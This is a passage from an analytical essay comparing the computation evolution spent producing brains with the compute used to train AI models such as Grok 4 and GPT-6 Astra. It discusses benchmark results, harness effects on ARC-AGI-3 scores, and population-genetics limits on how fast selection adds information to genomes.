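| OpenAI Five (the team game Dota 2) | 2019 | 7 × 10^22 | OpenAI's own figure | 18.2 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 2019 | 10^23 | Cotra's round number | 18.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
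| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens, both published | 17.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Chips and duration; Epoch AI grades it "low-precision" | 15.7 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens, both published | 15.4 | 4 | 40 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, duration and xAI's statements | 14.3 | 46 | 460 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Grok 3; a factor of about 2 | 14.3 | 50 | 500 |
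| Assumed value | 2026 | 10^27 | No estimate | 14.0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Assumed value | 2026 | 10^28 | No estimate | 13.0 | 1,000 (17 minutes) | 10,000 |

Models from before 2023 show how fast the gap has shrunk. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, which narrowed the gap by 3.2 orders of magnitude in five years. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are too close in training compute to tell which run was larger. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model in its records above 10^26 FLOP. If past trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

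The strongest closed models of 2026 have no comparable estimate. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate training compute for models that reason at length before answering, because that reasoning takes extra computation after training and so changes how scores relate to training compute. Its 2025 list of large models already included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without compute estimates. Informal guesses for the largest runs of 2026 go a little above 10^27.

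The two assumed values in the table cover the plausible range. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Enough hardware exists for a run of this size. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, which is at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take less than two and a half months. A run of 10^28 FLOP is 20 times the size of Grok 4's, and at 30% utilization it would have occupied all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 for about seven months.

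But a developer that has the chips won't necessarily use them in one run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5's, even though each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much as the one before.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the gap will shrink by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and close about 20 years after Grok 4. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The compute used in a single run can grow faster than that only if runs use a larger share of the world's chips every year, which must stop once a run uses all of them.

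Most of the gap comes from duration. A large training run takes about 10^7 seconds, or four months, while evolution took 10^16 seconds in Cotra's estimate, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. The other five orders come from speed. If Grok 4's run lasted about four months, its chips averaged 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, compared with 10^25 FLOP/s for the world's worms.

### The computation of one upbringing

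Training compute can also be compared with the computation one brain does as a person grows up. Cotra assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does 10^24 FLOP in that time. Training Grok 4 took 500 times that amount, and evolution took 10^17 times that amount.

The comparison with evolution is fairly safe, but the comparison with an upbringing is less so because it depends entirely on the FLOP/s of a human brain. The range that Cotra takes from Carlsmith for the simplest model of a synapse starts at 10^13 FLOP/s, which would make Grok 4's training equal to 50,000 lifetimes of brain computation. The range for more detailed models goes up to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would make it equal to only two and a half. If brains somehow ran at the physical limit of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a single lifetime would use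 14,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's training.

Comparisons with a human lifetime also differ greatly depending on whether they measure computation or experience. GPT-3's training took about a third of a lifetime's computation, but Cotra estimates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read as much text. GPT-3 used relatively little computation per word. For every second a person would have spent reading, training took about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of her estimate for a brain. The difference is larger for AlphaStar, which trained on what she estimates to be 10,000 lifetimes of experience, using a tenth of a lifetime's computation.

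Cotra's lifetime hypothesis puts the requirement well above 10^24 FLOP, partly because models already needed far more data than a person sees, and partly because babies may be born with knowledge that speeds up their learning, such as what a face looks like. She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a factor of 1,000, so under this hypothesis 10^27 FLOP would have an even chance of being enough to train a transformative model. Grok 4 used half of that. Cotra was sceptical of the hypothesis in 2020, partly because companies could already have afforded a training run of nearly 10^27 FLOP, and she thought they would have paid for one if it could produce something so valuable.

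### The search behind the final run

Comparing the 10^41 FLOP for evolution with the 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 overstates the gap, because the evolution figure includes every animal that died without leaving offspring, while the Grok 4 figure includes only the run that produced the released model. Before a final run, developers also train smaller models to test ideas, generate artificial training data, and train some models that they never release.

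In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went into the final training runs of released models. To check whether this was typical, they looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

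On these figures, the whole search costs between four and ten times as much as the final runs. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, because chips spend more time idle during experiments than during a final run, so the same money buys fewer operations. If experiments reached half the utilization of final runs, OpenAI's multiple would fall from ten to between five and six. None of the three companies is xAI, and the OpenAI figure is uncertain because it comes from investor documents that journalists saw before the year ended. Still, multiplying Grok 4's total by ten is generous on this evidence, and it narrows the gap by only one order of magnitude.

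Another approach is to count all the computation a leading laboratory uses for research and development in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 as the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's computation that year went to research and development, and the rest to running its products. Half of that capacity, at 30% utilization for a year, comes to about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, only slightly more than ten times Grok 4's total.

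A laboratory also builds on ideas that others developed on other computers. For instance, xAI uses the basic design of modern language models, which came from researchers at Google. Identifying which of the world's experiments contributed to a given model is hard, but all of them together cannot have used more computation than the world's AI chips supplied.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. It defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. A year of this is:

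1.6 × 10^7 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 10^30 FLOP

This total is far more than the search for better models can have used, because it assumes that every chip runs at full speed all year and includes chips used to answer users' questions or select advertisements. Adding earlier years barely changes it. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and if it had also tripled every year before that, all earlier years together would come to half of the latest year's total. More recent growth doesn't change the gap much either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would raise a year's total to about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP and reduce the gap from 11 orders of magnitude to 10.6. The chips of late 2025 would have to run at full speed for 100 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

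The researchers' thinking was part of the search too. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one brain does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, including sleep. There is no agreed count of AI researchers, but if there are 100,000, their brain activity in a year comes to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times the training compute of Grok 4. Their brain activity from birth to age 32, which includes everything they learned before entering the field, comes to 10^29 FLOP. It would take a million researchers, each counted over those 32 years, to match a year of computation by the world's AI chips.

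A higher estimate for the brain would raise these totals but wouldn't narrow the gap much. If a human synapse needs 100 FLOP per signal instead of one, a worm's synapse probably does too, so evolution's total would rise by about the same factor as the researchers'.

Each row of the next table uses a different compute count in place of Grok 4's final run, and the last two columns compare that count with 10^41 FLOP.

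| What the AI side includes | Total FLOP | Gap left (orders of magnitude) | Orders removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 | none |
| The brains of 100,000 researchers for a year | 3 × 10^27 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4 with experiments and failed runs, at ten times the final run | 5 × 10^27 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| A year of OpenAI's research and development at its end-2025 capacity | 8 × 10^27 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
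| The brains of 100,000 researchers from birth to age 32 | 10^29 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| All AI chips running at the end of 2025, at full speed for a year | 10^30 | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The rows overlap, so the orders of magnitude in the last column cannot be summed. The world's chips, their output in earlier years and the lives of 100,000 researchers together come to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 10.8 orders of magnitude. None of these totals includes the thinking of the far more numerous people who wrote the text that language models learn from.

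### The range of the gap

Estimates of evolution's computation vary much more than this. The next table combines four of them with three counts of AI compute. The lowest of the four is Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess, which they derive from the energy efficiency of the human body. The two highest use Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons. The lower of these assumes the simplest model of a single neuron, and the higher assumes the most detailed one.

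| Evolution's neural computation (FLOP) | Grok 4's final run (5 × 10^26) | With experiments and failed runs (5 × 10^27) | All AI chips for a year (10^30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^37 (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 10.6 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| 10^41 (Cotra) | 14.3 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| 3 × 10^44 (simplest single-neuron models) | 17.8 | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| 3 × 10^51 (most detailed neuron models) | 24.8 | 23.8 | 21.5 |

Across all the combinations, the gap ranges from about 7 to 25 orders of magnitude. Both ends are weak. Ahuja and Schmidt left a step unexplained in the estimate behind the low end, and the detailed neuron models behind the high end may include far more than behaviour depends on. Without those two rows, the range is 11 to 18. Counting only the last 10 million years of evolution, as Erdil suggests, gives a gap of 12.5 for Grok 4, which is also within this range.

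The size of the gap depends far more on the choice of neuron model than on how much AI computation is counted. Counting all the world's AI chips instead of a single training run shrinks the gap by 3.3 orders of magnitude, while replacing the simplest single-neuron model with the most detailed one widens it by seven. Even the smallest gap in the table, between the lowest figure for evolution and a year of computation on all the world's AI chips, is a factor of 20 million.

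## What the trained models match and what they do not

The gap measures relative efficiency only if evolution and training produced comparable things. Evolution produced people, and developers often say that a model "matches humans" at some task. The phrase needs a definition because it covers very different achievements.

### Matching humans on a task

A model *matches* a group of people on a set of tasks if, under stated conditions, it succeeds at least as often as a typical member of the group. Changing the people, the tasks, or the time, tools, attempts or memory allowed can reverse the result, so any comparison has to specify all of these.

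ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 test, consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), panels of experts solve all the puzzles, while the average test-taker solves 60%. A model that solves 80% therefore does better than the average test-taker but worse than the panels.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. In *Game2Player* (2026), 15 people new to PlayerBench, a collection of video games, completed 51.8% of its tasks. On another collection, GameWorld, the human figure is 77.1%. A model that completed 60% of the tasks in each would beat people only on PlayerBench.

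### Board games, video games, mathematics and software

In Go, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, so by that measure it matches any human player. But a program that beats normal opponents can still lose to someone who is looking for a weakness. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another strong program trained by self-play, using a tactic that a different program had discovered.

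The results in video games were more limited. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players in 2019, but below the very best. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 the same year, but in a version of the game with 17 characters instead of more than a hundred. Cotra attributes much of OpenAI Five's strength to fast combat, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. Each of these programs could play only the game it had trained on.

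The mathematics tests used for AI models have moved from school competitions to research problems. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal, within the contestants' time limit. The contestants are the world's strongest school students, and some of them scored higher. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Epoch AI's corrected version of the set has 43 problems, so Astra missed one. The score was reported without a success rate for mathematicians on the same problems, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with people.

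METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their performance on software tasks with a *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

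The success rate in that definition is low. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a task of *t* hours with this probability:

probability of success = 0.5^(*t*/16)

If a model completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and fails at a constant rate, it would complete 18% of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. It would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to 2.4 hours. These figures are illustrative, because METR's 16 hours is a lower bound and the failure rate may not be constant. People also fail at long tasks, so a 50% success rate doesn't by itself show that a model is less reliable than a person.

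Mathematics and software also differ from many jobs in that a computer can often check the answer, so developers can train models on these tasks with automatic scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three of which concentrate on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. Strong results in mathematics and software are therefore a poor guide to performance on work that is hard to score.

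### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, tests something closer to what evolution selected for. The player gets no instructions, sees a grid of coloured cells, takes one action at a time, and has to work out from the results what the objects do and how to win.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation tested its games on people. The foundation paid 486 members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

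The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes. The foundation divides roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level by the model's number, then squares the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the median person needed 10 gets (10/100)^2, or 1%. The median leaves out people who gave up on the level, which makes the human baseline harder to match.

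When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on games that the foundation does not publish. In September GPT-6 Astra took the same kind of test under two conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves to the game:

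- In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- In the Provider Adapter harness, its earlier reasoning stays available from one turn to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets long.

In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement that OpenAI published with the model.

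The memory matters more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

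ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with notes alone. The other harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person remembers the previous minute without writing it down. But OpenAI's engineers designed how Astra's memory works, so training alone did not produce the 99.9%.

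A harness can also contain much of the solution. When researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the games, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a more general harness that stores every past screen and lets the model look at any of them again. With it, Claude Opus 5's score on the 25 public games rose from 40.68 to 100, and the model took 57.4% fewer actions than first-time human players. This is weaker evidence than Astra's result, because the games were public before the models came out and the models may have trained on them.

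Even when the test games are private, a model may have trained on similar ones. The foundation suspects that developers trained earlier models, intentionally or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' code for colours without being given it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games have different mechanics from the public ones, which limits how much such practice could help, but some of what looks like fast learning may still be recall.

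### Where people still do better

Results from other games are more mixed. In *Reason to Play* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 solved 87% of levels and people solved 76%, in a comparable number of steps. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made the rules harder to guess by writing 20 text games with rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. Players had five or ten tries at each game.

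| Player | Best score | Average over all tries | Improvement per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top three human players | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| Top five human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |

The top human player reached a higher peak than any model and improved faster. Both models, however, did better on average across their tries. People also tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less. The table includes only the best human players, so it does not show that models lose to typical ones.

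Some of the models' failures were in planning. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent learned how to assign guests to safe rooms but did not think ahead, so a later guest had no safe room. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found that language agents' gains from repeated play were noisier and less durable than people's, though it treats its human data as only a first reference.

Vision is another weakness. When Han and colleagues rendered the public ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped from 99 to 84. The model took 20,640 actions, more than the 17,135 in the human baseline for the flat versions. On 39 questions about solving a maze or following one line through a tangle, it got 63.2% right even with their harness.

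None of these results involves handling a physical object. In 2020 Cotra listed tying knots, gluing and folding among the factory jobs that had been hard to automate because every instance differs slightly from the last. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of ability at such work, because its games are turn-based and follow fixed rules. ARC Prize says the games' narrow scope and fixed goals limit what can be concluded from Astra's score, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

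### A learner and a set of skills

Evolution produced genomes that grow animals able to learn skills. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list the strengths of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses. It directs the growth of a body and a brain, and the brain then learns a language, a trade or a game from experience. The brain uses about 20 watts and the whole body about 100.

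A training run produces a list of parameters. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times as much as the genome. The parameters hold the skills themselves, and in ordinary use they stay fixed after training. From then on, the model learns only *in context*, when a record of earlier events in its input changes what it does next.

Li and colleagues tested how much Claude Opus 5 depends on a record of its earlier tries at a game. When the model could see the full history, its score rose by 11.4 points between the early tries and the late ones. When they removed the history after each try, its score fell by 5.1 points, whereas a person would still have remembered something from the earlier tries.

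Unlike a brain, fixed parameters can also be copied, so a single training run can supply the same skills to any number of machines, whereas every child has to learn to read separately.

### How much experience each needs

Cotra's comparisons of training data with human lifetimes date from 2020 and are now history, but they show how much experience training took.

| Model | Experience in human time | Lifetimes |
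|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,000 years of reading | about 100 |
| OpenAI Five | 7,000 years of Dota 2 | about 200 |
| AlphaStar | 400,000 years of StarCraft II | about 10,000 |

Professional players of these games train for a few years, but they start with brains that evolution has already shaped, whereas the networks started from random parameters. A training run has to produce some of what evolution gave the players as well as what they learned during their lives, so these numbers make training look less efficient than it is.

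A recent experiment has the same limitation. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on simple video games. To reach the average score of people who had played for 100 seconds, the networks needed about 1 million steps on a version of Flappy Bird and 81 million on a version of CoinRun. If the games ran at 60 steps a second, a common rate for browser games, people had 6,000 steps, and the networks needed between 170 and 13,500 times as many. The limitation is that the people already knew that things fall and that obstacles are worth avoiding.

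It is fairer to compare a trained model with an adult on a game that is new to both. In such a comparison on ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed less experience than the person did.

In 2020 this ability hardly existed. Cotra knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning, without further training, something that takes a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game. She estimated that training such a model would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. She assumed that it would be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3 billion parameters. She also assumed that it would take an hour of play to tell which of two similar models learns better, so each training example had to be an hour long.

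Her estimate now looks too low for general-purpose models. Grok 4's training took about 25 times as much compute, and a later model in the same family, Grok-4.20, scored 0.1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. This result doesn't test her estimate directly, though, because she was estimating the compute for a model trained specifically to learn games.

### Which product to compare

On one reading, we should judge a model by what it can do, however much practice it needed. If one network can solve research problems, work on software for hours and pick up a new game, it does much of what people need intelligence for. The training compute already includes the practice, so needing so much experience is a problem mainly where experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect. Results on FrontierMath and METR's tasks in 2025 and 2026 support this reading.

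On the other reading, evolution's computation went mainly into producing the ability to learn quickly. Cotra thought natural selection had probably improved this ability over hundreds of millions of generations, and that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. If so, dividing 10^41 FLOP by the training compute of a model that learns slowly compares the computation needed to produce an efficient learner with the computation needed to learn one set of skills.

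Good evidence supported the second reading until mid-2026. Models that could write software for hours scored below 1% on games that members of the public worked out in minutes. Astra's result removes much of that evidence, since quickly learning a new video game was Cotra's own example of what models could not do. It is now hard to argue that models lack efficient learning altogether.

People finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about eight minutes, but they take years to become professional players or scientists. None of these results, however, shows a model with fixed parameters learning in a way that lasts and builds up over months, and the less durable gains in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* suggest that this would be difficult. The results therefore don't rule out the second reading if it is limited to this kind of long-term learning.

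But the choice of model barely changes the size of the gap. The gap is 14.3 orders of magnitude for Grok 4, whose model family did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. For Astra, which learns new games as efficiently as people do, the gap would still be 13 to 14 orders of magnitude if its training run used a plausible 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

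## What a round of selection and a gradient step each learn

The choice of model barely changes the gap, so the searches have to explain its size. The usual explanation is correct that gradient descent computes which way to move every parameter, while selection only provides information about which animals left more offspring. But much of the 10^41 FLOP had nothing to do with finding better animals, so the computation animals used to live has to be counted separately from the search.

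### One life, one score

Suppose each of Cotra's worm-sized animals lived for 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, which is roughly right for a small nematode. At 10^4 FLOP/s, its nervous system did 10^10 FLOP in that time, so the total splits into:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^10 FLOP per life = 10^31 lives

This is near the low end of computer scientist Eric Baum's very rough estimate, cited by Shulman and Bostrom, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth.

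The worm used the 10^10 FLOP to move, find food and perhaps learn something about its surroundings, but none of this was recorded in its genes. It affected later genomes only through how many of its offspring lived to breed, compared with other worms. Nearly all of evolution's neural computation therefore went into running animals, and the search consisted of the differences in how many offspring they had.

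AI training also spends computation on running the model it is improving. The forward pass takes a third of a language model's training computation, and playing the games took more than 99% of AlphaGo Zero's. The difference is that evolution ran far more trials. Training GPT-3 on one token took about 10^12 FLOP, a hundred times as much as a worm's whole life, but GPT-3 trained on only 3 × 10^11 tokens. Evolution ran about 3 × 10^19 times as many trials, each using a hundredth of the computation, and that accounts for the whole gap of 17.5 orders of magnitude between evolution and GPT-3.

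### Lives that added little to the search

An engineer would not have needed many of those 10^31 lives. Cotra points out that the size of a population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, not on how many trials a search needs. A larger population produces rare mutations sooner but does not make a useful one spread faster. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a mutation that raises the number of offspring by 1% takes about (2/0.01) × ln *N* generations to spread from one animal to all *N*. This works out to about 2,800 generations in a population of a million and 9,700 in a population of 10^21.

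The 10^21 animals also belonged to many species, and selection among worms changes only worm genomes. If the species ancestral to humans had a billion members at a time (nobody knows the real number), our ancestors made up one part in 10^12 of the animals alive. Some of the other animals affected our ancestors' evolution as their food, predators and competitors. If intelligence evolves only by luck, the other species were also separate chances for it to evolve.

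Luck also makes each life a poor test of an animal's genes. Suppose half of all animals survive to breed, and a mutation raises the chance from 50% to 50.5%. To distinguish that difference clearly from chance, someone would have to compare about 80,000 carriers with 80,000 animals that lack the mutation. At 10^10 FLOP per life, this comparison takes 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Selection often fails to keep such a mutation. A new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading, and otherwise it disappears by chance while it is still rare. An engineer could instead give every animal the same tasks and score only those. Shulman and Bostrom think such a test could take far less computation than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

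Selection also favored many traits besides intelligence, and sometimes worked against it. Shulman and Bostrom note that a cleverer animal may need more energy and take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to be useful. A species can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer would see the problem and work around it, or set a series of gradually harder tests.

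Their list includes two more kinds of waste: lethal mutations keep recurring, and selection makes no use of similarities between mutations. An engineer who had seen twenty different changes to one gene kill the animal would stop changing that gene. But this waste affects the 10^41 much less than it affects the number of trials, because the 10^41 is a total of neural activity, and an embryo that dies before its neurons work adds almost nothing to it. The 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today add nothing, however much selection acted on them, because they have no neurons.

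Most of these savings are available to someone who uses selection without gradients. They may explain a large part of the gap, but they are not evidence that gradient descent is the better method.

### How much a generation can add to a genome

Another way to measure the search is by how much information it put into the genome. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) defines genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. By this definition, a gene variant that starts in a fraction *p* of the population and spreads to all of it adds log2(1/*p*) bits.

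If a population doubles each generation by breeding and half of the young then die, no variant can more than double its share in one generation. A variant that starts in one animal in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to every animal. Its spread adds log2(1,024) = 10 bits, or at most one bit per generation.

Actual selection is usually weaker than that. Kimura showed that the rate of information gain is proportional to the *substitutional load*, the fitness a population gives up while a better variant replaces an older one. He used a load of 0.199, which gives 0.199/ln 2, or 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 10^8 bits (12 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

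Even this may overstate how much information selection creates. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection? (2025)* argues that when there are only two genotypes, finding out which is fitter answers one yes-or-no question and so creates at most one bit. Yet Kimura's formula gives ten bits if the fitter genotype starts in one animal out of 1,024.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. He counts only information that shows in the animals' traits. A species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed gains one bit. If each pair has *n* offspring, his limit is about log2(*n*/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. All of an animal's traits share this limit, so he expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation. At 20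 years per generation, selection would have added less than 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) to the brain's design over the past two million years, as the brain of an early human ancestor evolved into ours.

### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 for species that reproduce sexually. In his model a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The species gains about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √*G* bits with *recombination*, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring.

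If a genome has 10,000 positions set at random, the average animal has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50, so the fitter half average about 5,040. If offspring are copies of a single parent, descendants of the best few animals soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. If two parents' genomes mix, the offspring differ from one another nearly as much as before, and selection can add a similar number of good positions in the next generation. The gain per generation is large because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of positions.

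To get a total, we can assume 10^9 generations between the first neurons and modern humans, or one every seven months. Worms that live for 12 days would have had about 18 times as many, but fish and mammals take longer to breed. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 pairs of bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each pair has four possible values, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

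| Assumed rate | Bits per generation | Product over 10^9 generations | Compared with the genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 3 × 10^8 bits (36 megabytes) | 5% |
| Limit without recombination | 1 | 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) | 17% |
| MacKay's model with recombination, √*G* | 77,000 | 8 × 10^13 bits (10 terabytes) | 13,000 times |

The first product is an estimate, and the other two are upper bounds that hold only if their models are correct. None of them measures how much information the genome contains, because they don't account for what the first animals with neurons already had or what later mutations destroyed. At MacKay's rate, selection could fill the genome in about 80,000 generations, so the limit would be the genome's size rather than the speed of selection.

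Worden thinks MacKay's model is irrelevant to any living species, because the benefits of good genes do not simply add up. A cell gets energy from a cycle of chemical reactions, each of which needs its own working enzyme, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. In an eye or a brain, many parts have to fit together before any of them is useful. Bad variants also greatly outnumber good ones, so many generations pass before a good one appears and selection can spread it.

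Selection in MacKay's model depends only on how the animals rank, and multiplying positive numbers gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so the point about products is weaker than it looks. Changes that help only in combination are a real problem for the model. So is the long wait for good variants, because MacKay's population starts with half its positions right.

The evidence does not settle the dispute. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, report that many small-effect genes commonly influence a single trait, which is closer to MacKay's picture. They measure information by how much selection narrows the range of outcomes, compared with evolution by chance alone, and prove a more general bound:

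bits gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, *C* is the average cost of selection per individual in bits, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The cost can't exceed the variance in relative fitness. For a sexual population of a million and a cost of 0.01 bits, the bound is 20,000 bits per generation. This allows gains far above one bit but doesn't show that any species achieves them. Hledík and colleagues think the human genome probably holds far less than its maximum of 6 × 10^9 bits, because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

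A simulation has contradicted one popular version of the stricter limit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, used that version to argue for a ceiling on how much meaningful information a genome can support. Yudkowsky later added that his own simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match the result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If this is true in general, the whole human genome could be meaningful.

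The 10^41 FLOP covers every species with neurons, but the 10^9 bits covers only the line leading to one of them. Selection was adding information to the genomes of all the others at the same time, so dividing the first figure by the second, which yields 10^32 FLOP per bit, doesn't give the computation evolution needed to learn each bit.

### The cost of a slope

Gradient descent gets more from each trial because backpropagation reuses its arithmetic. Suppose the house-price network is given a house of 80 square metres that is 30 years old. Its final unit multiplies the output of one intermediate unit by 2, and that output is above zero. Raising the parameter that multiplies the area by 1 raises the intermediate unit's output by 80 and the price by 2 × 80 = 160. Raising the parameter that multiplies the age by 1 raises the price by 2 × 30 = 60, and raising the added parameter by 1 raises the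 price by 2.

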